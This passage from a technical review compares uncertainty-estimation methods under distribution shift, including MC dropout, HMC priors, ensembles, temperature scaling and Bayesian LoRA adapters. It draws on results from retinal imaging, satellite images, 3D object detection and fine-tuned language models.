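The prior helped little on digits with added fog or brightness, because these corruptions raise the average value of the pixels. If every pixel rises by $c$, the output of a convolutional filter changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights. For example, with a rise of 1.44, as in the brightness test, the output of a filter whose weights sum to 0.5 would change by 0.72 everywhere. A second prior, which pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions.

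Neither prior helps with every kind of shift. In another test, ten pixels revealed the digit's class during training but not at test time. A convolutional network was more accurate with HMC (64.3%) than with ordinary training (48.6%), though a deep ensemble reached 73.0%. The EmpCov prior barely changed HMC's accuracy (64.4%) and worsened its likelihood. The misleading pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the prior allows large weights on them.

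### What this implies for dropout

If training has brought the weight on a black pixel to zero, that weight is also zero in every sub-network that MC dropout samples. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that dropout should therefore be about as robust as ordinary training in this respect. Deep ensembles are robust for a similar reason, since each member is an ordinary trained network.

This robustness makes dropout's uncertainty estimates less informative. If every pass ignores the newly lit pixel, the pixel adds nothing to the disagreement between passes. Dropout stays accurate by ignoring the new variation, which may partly explain its flat bands in the regression tests of Djupskås and colleagues. If the new variation matters for the label, dropout gives no warning. Its poor approximation to the posterior therefore doesn't explain its failures under corruption, and a better approximation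 would not necessarily help.

In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) trained 50 networks with dropout, ran each once with a random mask, and averaged the predictions. They compared this stochastic ensemble with an ordinary ensemble of 50 networks and with the published HMC samples, this time averaging all three runs.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
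|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HMC | 90.7% | 0.059 | 71.1% | 0.079 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | 88.8% | 0.028 | 78.5% | 0.042 | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 0.057 | 76.3% | 0.064 | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | HMC | 67.4% | 0.131 | 42.1% | 0.113 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary ensemble | 62.8% | 0.157 | 49.3% | 0.115 | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout ensemble | 68.5% | 0.124 | 48.4% | 0.089 | 61.1% |

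Adding dropout brought the ensemble closer to HMC in nearly every way, including HMC's weakness on corrupted images. On both datasets, the dropout ensemble was more accurate than the ordinary one on clean images and less accurate on corrupted ones. Under corruption, dropout made calibration (ECE) worse on CIFAR-10 but better on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by only one point.

Balabanov and colleagues chose the drop rates to imitate HMC, not to get the best predictions, so the results don't show how well a dropout ensemble could do on corrupted images with a rate chosen for them. They do show that closeness to the posterior is a poor target if the aim is accuracy on shifted data.

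### Noise on units as imitation corruption

Some kinds of noise in a network may help on corrupted images for a reason unrelated to the posterior. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, multiply each unit's output by a random number and keep the weights fixed. Dropout is the special case where the number is zero or one. They instead draw the number from a mixture of normal distributions, whose means and spreads the network learns.

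They view this noise as an imitation of corrupted inputs, because blurring an image changes the outputs of every layer, as does multiplying units by random numbers. A network that has learned to give the right answer despite the noise may therefore also withstand corruption. To check this, they drew random multipliers and searched for a small change to the image that would have the same effect on the network's output. The resulting distortions were visible, and the network was robust to those that corresponded to its own noise.

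Ordinary variational training tends to reduce the noise over time, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. Trinh and colleagues counteract this by adding a reward for entropy to the evidence lower bound:

$$\text{evidence lower bound}+\gamma\,H\big[q(z)\big],$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of the multipliers. Doubling the standard deviation of a normally distributed multiplier raises its entropy by 0.69, so a larger $\gamma$ gives noisier units. In contrast to the losses that reward certainty in predictions, this term rewards randomness inside the network.

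The best value of $\gamma$ increased with the severity of the corruption, and values that suited strong corruption reduced performance on clean images. This makes $\gamma$ hard to tune in practice, because tuning it on source data will give too little noise, and using the target data instead invalidates the test.

Trinh and colleagues compared the method with SWAG, a cyclical sampler and a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss. They used 19 corruptions at five strengths. Under corruption, the noisy networks had the lowest error and NLL on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but SWAG was better on CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the noisy networks were less well calibrated than the others, but their ECE rose much less as the corruption grew. The comparison included neither MC dropout nor temperature scaling, so part of the gain in calibration may come from lower confidence overall.

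The entropy reward amounts to sampling from a "hot" posterior, with a temperature above 1, while HMC was more robust to noise with a cold one. These findings are compatible because extra randomness in a Bayesian network's weights also affects weights that the training data never tested. The random multipliers, by contrast, act on units whose fixed weights have already adapted to the noise during training, and they leave any weight of zero at zero.

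### Noise in training but not in prediction

If noise works by imitating corruption, much of its benefit could come from training, and a single pass without noise might be enough for prediction. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) studied noise applied only during training. They compared noise in seven places, including the inputs, labels, units, weights and gradients, and tuned how often and how strongly to apply each type.

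The most consistently effective types of noise for images were random cropping and flipping, and AugMix, which passes each training image through a sequence of image-processing operations. Dropout worked best for text, and Gaussian noise worked best for regression on tabular data. Combining several types of noise helped, and good settings often carried over to other datasets of the same kind, but rarely from images to text or tables. The best noise for accuracy was often not the best for calibration.

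These results suggest that a network trained with AugMix and run once is a stronger baseline for corrupted images than the plain network. In the HMC experiments, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained all their networks without cropping, flipping or any other random changes to the images, because such changes don't fit the definition of the likelihood. HMC and the methods compared with it therefore all lacked one of the most effective defences against corruption. AugMix's changes to images resemble artificial corruption more than they resemble a change of hospital, so its advantage may be smaller on related datasets.

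### A prior that depends on the new input

The EmpCov prior makes a network ignore variation that was absent from training. Slavutsky and Blei take the opposite approach and make the network less certain about inputs that show such variation. Their prior depends on the new input $x^*$ as well as on the training inputs. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, it is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\ \propto\ \prod_y\Big[p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\prod_{i=1}^N p(y\mid x_i,\theta)\Big].$$

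The product runs over all possible labels $y$, so the prior can be computed without the new input's label. With two classes, $x^*$ contributes a factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of disease. The factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.09 for a prediction of 0.9. The prior therefore favours weights that give the new case a probability close to 0.5.

For the new patient with $x_2=2$, the three equally good settings gave probabilities of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.27. Their factors are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.197, so the second setting gets 10% of the weight and the other two get 45% each. This lowers the average probability from 0.65 to 0.55 and raises its entropy from 0.647 to 0.689, almost the maximum of 0.693. For a source patient, all three settings give the same probability, so the weighting has no effect.

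The formula amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each label at every training input. For a correctly labelled training example, the likelihood and the prior together contribute $p^2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct label. This is highest at $p=2/3$, so the method, if applied literally, would make a very flexible classifier underconfident even on examples it had learned perfectly.

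Slavutsky and Blei approximate the posterior. They first train an ordinary network, then fix all its layers except the last. A second network takes the features of the new input and a summary of the training data, and outputs a mean and variance for each weight in the last layer. They train this second network without target data by drawing many small random samples from the training set. These samples differ by chance, which imitates shifts. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on synthetic and real data.

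Small samples of the training set can imitate a change in the mix of familiar cases, such as a higher share of elderly patients, but not a pixel lighting up for the first time, because that pixel is black in every sample. If ordinary training has also set the fixed layers' weights on that pixel to zero, those layers produce the same features whether or not it is lit, so the prior can't respond to the change.

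## Results on related datasets

Few studies have tested MC dropout on separately collected datasets, where patients, cameras and labelling habits can all change at once. Even fewer report accuracy, calibration and error detection together on the target data. The most complete test is on eye disease data.

### Retinal photographs from two countries

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks to detect moderate or worse cases, for which guidelines recommend seeing an eye specialist. They trained the networks on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US collection, and tested them on 42,670 other EyePACS photographs and 2,929 from APTOS, an Indian collection whose images are noisier and come from different cameras and patients.

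They chose all settings on US data, averaged five passes for each random method, and put three networks in each ensemble. Besides the variational method with independent weights, they tested function-space inference, which compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. In this method, only the last layer was random.

| Method | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | ECE, US | ECE, India | NLL, US | NLL, India |
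|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6% | 86.2% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.27 | 2.68 |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Variational, independent weights | 85.7% | 84.1% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| Variational ensemble | 87.8% | 87.0% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
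| Function-space | 89.8% | 87.6% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.6% | 88.9% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

MC dropout was the best single network on US photographs, 2.3 points more accurate than the plain network. In India the lead shrank to 0.6 points, about one standard error. It kept more of its advantage in calibration, but its ECE tripled, from 0.03 to 0.09. Its NLL of 1.07 was worse than the 0.693 from giving every patient a probability of 0.5, even though it diagnosed 87% of them correctly. It must have given some wrong answers extremely high probabilities. Of the 12 methods tested, only two ensembles had an NLL below 0.693 in India.

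The AUC, by contrast, rose for every method on the Indian photographs, from 0.914 to 0.940 for MC dropout. The British health service recommends at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for such systems. Only the two dropout methods met this standard on the US photographs, but nearly all the methods met it on the Indian ones. The networks evidently ranked Indian patients well, but the predicted probabilities and the cut-off no longer suited them. Band and colleagues found that the difference in the share of diseased patients did not explain the better ranking, and they suggest demographics or camera type as possible causes.

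The benchmark does not include temperature scaling or a single run of the dropout-trained network without noise. Part of MC dropout's better calibration may therefore come from lower confidence overall or from dropout during training.

### Sending uncertain cases to a doctor

Band and colleagues also simulated a clinic that refers the most uncertain cases to a doctor and lets the network diagnose the rest. They measured uncertainty with predictive entropy.

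The next table gives the accuracy on the Indian patients who remain after half are referred. The last two columns, calculated from the accuracies, give the share of the network's errors that fell in the referred half. Referring patients at random would catch 50% of the errors.

| Method | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
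| Plain network | 87.6% | 85.4% | 82% | 55% |
| MC dropout | 88.1% | 88.2% | 86% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.4% | 90.1% | 86% | 70% |
| MC dropout ensemble | 88.0% | 87.7% | 87% | 52% |
| Variational, independent weights | 92.1% | 92.7% | 81% | 75% |
| Variational ensemble | 93.7% | 94.0% | 81% | 76% |

On US photographs, referring the most uncertain half of patients caught 86% of MC dropout's errors. On photographs from India, it caught 55%, which was no more than with the plain network and hardly more than referring a random half would catch. Combining three dropout networks didn't help either.

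The variational network was the least accurate in both tables before referral, but in India it was much better at identifying its own errors. If doctors diagnose every referred case correctly, referring half the Indian patients would reduce wrong diagnoses from 15.9% to 4.0% of patients with the variational network, and from 13.2% to 6.0% with MC dropout. The better choice therefore depends on how many cases the clinic can refer. This could not have been learned from the US results, where MC dropout was better at every referral rate reported.

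When MC dropout referred 70% of the Indian cases, the AUC among the remaining patients fell even more sharply, from 0.940 to 0.653. Band and colleagues conclude that referral by uncertainty harmed performance for most methods. This seems too strong, since referral removes the patients with the most uncertain predictions and so changes which patients the AUC compares. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it rose slightly for MC dropout.

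MC dropout did not make entropy more useful for detecting photographs from another country. The AUROC for telling Indian from US photographs was 0.376 with and without dropout. A value below 0.5 means that the networks were usually more certain about the unfamiliar photographs.

MC dropout did far better in a test within EyePACS. The researchers trained on cases no worse than moderate and tested on 3,524 severe ones. MC dropout recognised 86.4% of them, compared with 74.4% for the plain network and 74.5% for the ensemble. Its ECE was 0.06, against 0.23 and 0.15. With half the cases referred, its accuracy reached 99.5%. All these patients had the disease, so the test could not measure false alarms. Severe cases also tend to show stronger versions of signs the network had already learned, which may make this shift easier than a change of country.

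Using a small labelled sample from the target country to choose settings improved accuracy there. Band and colleagues chose the settings again using 733 Indian photographs along with the US ones, but did not train on the Indian photographs. MC dropout's accuracy in India rose from 86.8% to 87.6%, its NLL fell from 1.07 to 0.77 and its ECE fell from 0.09 to 0.08. Its US accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The deep ensemble's accuracy in India also rose by 0.8 points, but its ECE and NLL got slightly worse.

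### What simpler methods achieve

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test MC dropout. They leave Bayesian networks out of scope and refer readers to a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, which, by their account, found ensembling more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method. But their study gives the best picture of the simpler methods that dropout has to beat. They trained 420 models for eight tasks:

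| Task | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, healthy or diseased | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
| Retinopathy, five grades | EyePACS, US | APTOS, India, and Messidor, France |
| Breast density | One mammography scanner | Other scanners and a different image type |
| Tumour tissue | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Animals in camera traps | Some locations | Other locations |
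| Everyday objects, two tasks | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Objects in 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings |

Only the first two use separately collected datasets throughout, while the others mostly divide one collection by hospital, scanner, place or image type.

The researchers compared several ways to reduce overconfidence during training. Label smoothing lowers a training label's probability from 1 to a slightly smaller value, which was 0.975 for two classes at the strength they used. Entropy regularisation rewards less certain predictions. Without correction of the probabilities after training, combining the two methods gave the lowest target ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On both everyday-object tasks with new subtypes, the ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method worked as consistently alone, and when the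 researchers corrected the probabilities after training, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

The most effective correction for single networks used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out source data, about one for every ten source images, and labelled each texture with equal probabilities for all classes. They then fitted a temperature to the combined set. This did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, even on medical images, which look nothing like textures.

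A small calculation may explain why it works. Suppose a two-class network is right on 95.3% of 1,000 source images and gives each answer a probability of 0.953, so the best temperature is 1. If we add 100 texture images on which it is equally confident, the average label probability of its answers falls to $(953+50)/1100=0.912$, and the best temperature rises to about 1.29. Every answer then has a confidence of 0.912, which is too low for the source data but closer to the network's accuracy on target data where it makes more errors. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several tasks, with calibration improving on the target data and worsening on the source data.

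Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted data than their members, with every correction tested. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave better results on the target, while fitting one to the average gave better results on the source on most tasks. The texture images often made ensembles worse. Averaging members that disagree already lowers confidence, so reducing it further may lower it too far.

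The best results came from foundation models, large networks pretrained on very broad data, which the researchers fine-tuned for each task. These were better calibrated on both source and target data than networks trained from scratch, and a further test showed that their size was not the reason. For anyone who has the resources to use several models, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fine-tuning foundation models, fitting an ordinary temperature to each and averaging them. For a single model, they recommend adding unrelated images when fitting the temperature.

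### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining does not always have this benefit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and the last used random filters. The shifts were simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur, so the study did not test the networks on separately collected data.

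On clean images, the satellite and photograph networks were similarly well calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.034 and 0.038. Under medium cloud, the third of five levels, the ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite networks and 0.241 for the photograph networks. Average accuracy across all 16 networks fell from 84% to 34%. The satellite networks' features changed less when clouds appeared, which may have kept their confidence high, but the evidence for this explanation is only a correlation.

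A temperature fitted on 400 clean images barely changed the ECE under medium cloud, leaving it at 0.403 for the satellite networks and 0.251 for the others. Averaging five separately trained classifiers lowered this ECE by about 0.04 for the satellite networks and 0.01 for the others. For one network, the ensemble reduced ECE under medium cloud but increased it under the heaviest cloud.

These were weak ensembles, because all five members used the same fixed features. A linear classifier with a penalty on its weights also has a single best solution, so different random starts should lead to similar answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of whole networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

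Refusing to classify the least certain 10% of images also stopped helping as the shift grew, because many wrong predictions had confidence as high as the correct ones. Lehmann and colleagues did not test MC dropout. For real shifts, they point to EarthShift, a benchmark covering new regions, sensors and periods. On that benchmark, pretraining on satellite images worked no better than pretraining on ordinary photographs, and accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20% with either. EarthShift does not measure calibration.

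### Objects around a car

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) studied two detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions. One used cameras and the other used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. MC dropout used six passes, and the ensemble had six networks. The calibration error in the table resembles ECE but compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct.

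| Method | Camera, mAP | Camera, calibration error | Lidar, mAP | Lidar, calibration error | Camera, Boston to Singapore, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected detector | 38.3% | 8.6% | 54.5% | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| MC dropout | 36.9% | 9.5% | 51.8% | 16.5% | – |
| Deep ensemble | 33.2% | 9.1% | 50.8% | 16.0% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 38.3% | 5.3% | 54.5% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 38.3% | 3.0% | 54.5% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
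| Density-aware isotonic regression | 38.4% | 3.0% | 54.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

All the results except those in the last column are for familiar data. Both sampling methods lowered accuracy and slightly worsened calibration, which is surprising for an ensemble. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the way they combined the detections. Each pass produces its own set of boxes, and an algorithm decides which boxes belong to the same object. In crowded scenes it often merged neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones. Using 12 passes or networks did not help. The results are therefore a poor test of the uncertainty itself, but they are a reason to be cautious about using repeated passes for this task.

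Isotonic regression replaces each confidence by a value from a fitted curve that never decreases. In the table, it and temperature scaling use a separate correction for each kind of object. The density-aware version also takes into account how closely an object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. The same idea gives temperature scaling a separate temperature for each object:

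$$T_i=T\,\big(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d_i)\big),$$

where $d_i$ measures how familiar the features are, in standard deviations from the average, and $\gamma$ limits the adjustment. With $T=1.5$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $s=-1$, an object of average familiarity gets a temperature of 1.5, and one that is a standard deviation less familiar gets 2.07.

For the last column, the researchers trained the camera detector and fitted the corrections on scenes from Boston, then tested on scenes from Singapore in the same collection. Isotonic regression still halved the calibration error, and the density-aware version reduced it further. Neither this test nor their main comparison on corrupted data included MC dropout or ensembles. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that, under corruption, ordinary corrections left the calibration error close to that of the uncorrected detector. This is true when all objects share one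 correction, but with a separate correction for each kind of object, isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's error from 13.0% to 7.4%.

### Switching activation functions at random

The newest alternative to dropout randomises the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) let each unit choose at random between its usual function and another one:

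$$h=(1-m)\,\sigma_{\text{usual}}(z)+m\,\sigma_{\text{other}}(z),$$

where $m$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The choice is random in both training and prediction. They average five passes and use the variance between them as the uncertainty. If the usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, and the other is tanh, an input of 2 gives either 2 or 0.96, and an input of −1 gives either 0 or −0.76. The unit therefore always passes something on when its input is positive, whereas dropout would sometimes remove it.

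On in-distribution images from four segmentation datasets, the method beat MC dropout in every comparison of accuracy and calibration. For retinal blood vessels, its F1 score was 81.0%, compared with 79.4% for MC dropout, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, compared with 0.032. It also had a lower ECE than a five-network ensemble on three datasets and tied on the fourth.

For the cross-dataset tests, Sarhangzadeh and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over each image and measured how well this average separated target images from source images. The table gives the AUROC.

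| Task | Source | Target | MC dropout | Activation switching | Deep ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads from the air | Massachusetts | RoadTracer | 0.531 | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| Retinal blood vessels | DRIVE | CHASE-DB1 | 0.822 | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.899 |
| Tissue under an electron microscope | CREMI | ISBI 2012 | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.857 | 0.931 |

Activation switching beat MC dropout each time, by much more than its own variation over three training runs. On road images, though, no method did much better than guessing. More importantly, the researchers give no segmentation accuracy or ECE for the target datasets, and they don't test whether uncertainty on those datasets is higher where the network is wrong.

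They also did not compare the method with an ordinary network after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, using five random passes instead of one reduced ECE from 0.026 to 0.009, but a single random pass is a weak baseline.

### Better predictions and better warnings

MC dropout shows little sign of improving accuracy on separately collected data. Its gain over the plain network on Indian photographs was within the noise, and in the cross-hospital mortality test, random dropout hardly beat a program that predicted survival for everyone. Ensembles of whole networks have a somewhat better record, but even they can lose accuracy when their outputs are hard to combine, as happened with the 3D detectors.

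How well a correction fitted on source data works seems to depend on how far the target data differ. It worked for a detector moved from Boston to Singapore but not for satellite images under cloud, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. A temperature that suits the classifier at the higher accuracy is unlikely to suit it at the lower one. The correction that used texture images held up better under moderate shifts because it deliberately lowered confidence in advance.

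On the data from India, MC dropout improved the plain network's ECE from 0.13 to 0.09 and more than halved its NLL, but referral caught the same share of errors with both. Average uncertainty can also be a poor guide to accuracy. On COCO-O, two of the detectors lost most of their accuracy while their entropy rose by a third or less.

A method's uncertainty estimates can also help catch errors even when they don't identify unfamiliar data. The deep ensemble was usually more certain about Indian photographs than US ones, with an AUROC of 0.417 for telling them apart, but referring the half of patients with the least certain predictions still caught 70% of its errors.

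## Results for fine-tuned language models

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, then often fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples for one task. Fine-tuning is an extreme case of over-parameterisation. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, while OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, has 4,957 training questions, or one for every 1.6 million weights. Many weight settings can fit such a small set perfectly, and the fine-tuned model is often far too confident.

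Storing or sampling many versions of eight billion weights is expensive, so researchers usually restrict the randomness to small added matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, $A$ has eight rows and $B$ has eight columns, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. Fine-tuning changes only these matrices, called adapters. At two bytes per weight, ten copies of the whole model would take up 160 gigabytes, while ten sets of adapters, with 4.5 million weights per set, take up about 90 megabytes in total.

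All the sampled models share the same pretrained weights, so their disagreement does not reflect uncertainty about those weights. The ensembles of satellite-image classifiers had a similar weakness because their members shared the same fixed features.

### Random masks over adapter components

DALorRA, one of the newest methods, uses masks. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used it in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* to reduce the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA from 0.098 with ordinary LoRA to 0.031, while accuracy stayed almost the same (88.2% against 87.9%). MC dropout left the ECE at 0.098.

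The product $BA$ is a sum of eight components, each made from one column $b_j$ of $B$ and one row $a_j$ of $A$. DALorRA switches whole components on and off:

$$W=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{8}z_j\,b_j a_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise. Each matrix therefore has $2^8=256$ possible adapters. The method learns the probabilities with a smoothed mask much like the one in Concrete Dropout, and a penalty keeps them near a chosen prior. This adds only 520 parameters, one for each component of the 65 matrices with adapters. At prediction time, the method averages ten masks.

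Zhang and colleagues also tried removing a fixed number of components at random, as dropout would. Even with the best number, which depended on the task, this did worse than using learned probabilities. They report that a single pass that replaces each $z_j$ with its average was still competitive in calibration, so much of the benefit may come from training with masks. The single pass is much faster, since prediction averaged over ten masks took six to eight times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

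In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) model the uncertainty in the adapters using a method inspired by Gaussian processes. For models with 7 to 30 billion weights, they report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and up to 76% in NLL. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and 20% to the training cost.

### Older ways to randomise an adapter

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares most of the established methods. Its MC dropout uses a drop rate of 0.1 in the adapters and averages ten passes. Its deep ensemble consists of ten separately trained sets of adapters.

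Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of trained adapters. Like subnetwork inference, it predicts with a linearised model, but it draws random scores for the answers and averages the resulting probabilities. Even with a compressed curvature matrix, it needs far more memory than the other methods as models get larger.

*BLoB* (2024) introduced a method that learns the distribution during fine-tuning. Every entry of $A$ has a mean and a standard deviation, and each pass uses

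$$W=W_0+B(A_\mu+A_\sigma\odot\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh normal noise. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, and prediction averages ten draws. If an entry has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, about two thirds of the draws lie between 0.15 and 0.25.

Two methods from 2025 simplify this. ScalaBL puts the noise on eight numbers between $B$ and $A$, where DALorRA has its zeros and ones. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to adapters that are already trained and searches for the largest amount that barely changes the loss on the training data. A third method, C-LoRA, makes the noise depend on the question.

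### From elementary science to college physics

Zhang and colleagues trained models on OpenBookQA, then tested them on other question sets without further training. These included ARC-Challenge, which contains the harder questions from a collection of school science exams, and college-level physics questions.

| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, physics | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, physics | NLL, ARC-Challenge | NLL, physics |
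|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 81.5% | 42.4% | 0.098 | 0.145 | 0.384 | 1.07 | 2.25 |
| MC dropout | 81.4% | 46.5% | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.331 | 1.03 | 2.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.6% | 44.4% | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.268 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 81.1% | 46.2% | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.132 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| BLoB | 78.7% | 47.0% | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| TFB | 81.1% | 46.6% | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.163 | 0.60 | 1.26 |
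| C-LoRA | 81.6% | 40.4% | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.55 | 1.88 |
| DALorRA | 81.6% | 47.2% | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.155 | 0.54 | 1.25 |

The accuracies are too close to show which method is more accurate. The standard error is over two percentage points on the 299 ARC-Challenge questions and about five on the 102 physics questions.

The differences in calibration are much larger. MC dropout hardly improved on ordinary LoRA. On physics, both MC dropout, with an NLL of 2.02, and the ensemble did worse than the 1.39 from giving all four answers equal probability. The methods that learn or fit a distribution for the adapters did better, apart from C-LoRA, but even DALorRA's 1.25 is only slightly better than equal probabilities.

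Zhang and colleagues say that DALorRA had the best or second-best ECE in nine of ten tests. By their own figures it was eight, because two other methods had a lower ECE on physics and two did on college chemistry. The ranking of methods on these two small test sets means little. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 100 questions, with confidences spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, would have an ECE of about 0.11 by chance with the paper's 15 confidence groups.

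Laplace-LoRA's results on ARC-Challenge are odd. With an NLL of 1.17 at 81% accuracy, the model must have been extremely confident in its wrong answers, because very low confidence in correct answers would have made the ECE much higher than 0.078. Samplawski and colleagues found that a Laplace-LoRA model trained on ARC-Challenge itself was severely underconfident, with an accuracy of 88% and an ECE of 0.429.

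### Temperature scaling again

Zhang and colleagues did not compare DALorRA with temperature scaling, but Samplawski and colleagues included temperature scaling in a similar test. They trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on OpenBookQA and tested it on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. The last three columns are averages over the five subjects, calculated from their results.

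| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, new subjects | ECE, new subjects | NLL, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.209 | 39.8% | 0.306 | 1.72 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.056 | 39.8% | 0.142 | 1.26 |
| MC dropout | 0.197 | 40.4% | 0.294 | 1.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.175 | 41.8% | 0.260 | 1.55 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.122 | 40.4% | 0.222 | 1.46 |
| TFB | 0.110 | 40.2% | 0.212 | 1.43 |
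| BLoB | 0.052 | 40.8% | 0.137 | 1.25 |
| ScalaBL | 0.046 | 40.6% | 0.148 | 1.25 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the ECE on the new subjects and nearly matched BLoB, with one pass per question instead of ten. A temperature fitted on source data had barely improved calibration on satellite images under cloud. This may be because those classifiers were well calibrated on clean images, so there was little to correct, while the small language model was already very overconfident on its source questions.

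These question sets are also a weak test of fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after it, so its accuracy depends mainly on pretraining. The pretraining text may have contained some of the questions. Samplawski and colleagues argue that Bayesian fine-tuning on such sets is a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model that can already do the task.

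The amount of training data matters more than the choice among the better methods. On Winogrande, where the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | NLL, 160 training questions | NLL, 10,234 training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 3.03 | 0.36 |
| MC dropout | 2.99 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.54 | 0.36 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.37 |

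BLoB prevented most of the extreme overconfidence when there were few training examples, but there was almost none to prevent when there were many. Temperature scaling had an unrealistic advantage in the first column because Samplawski and colleagues had 30,164 labelled questions for validation, which someone with only 160 training questions would not have. BLoB needs no separate calibration set.

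Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage in choosing which examples to label. Each model learned to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas, starting with ten labelled examples and receiving ten more at a time. The Bayesian methods picked examples by mutual information and the others by entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning, and MC dropout did about as well as BLoB. Disagreement between passes may therefore help in choosing data to label even where it adds little to calibration.

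### Anchoring to an early model

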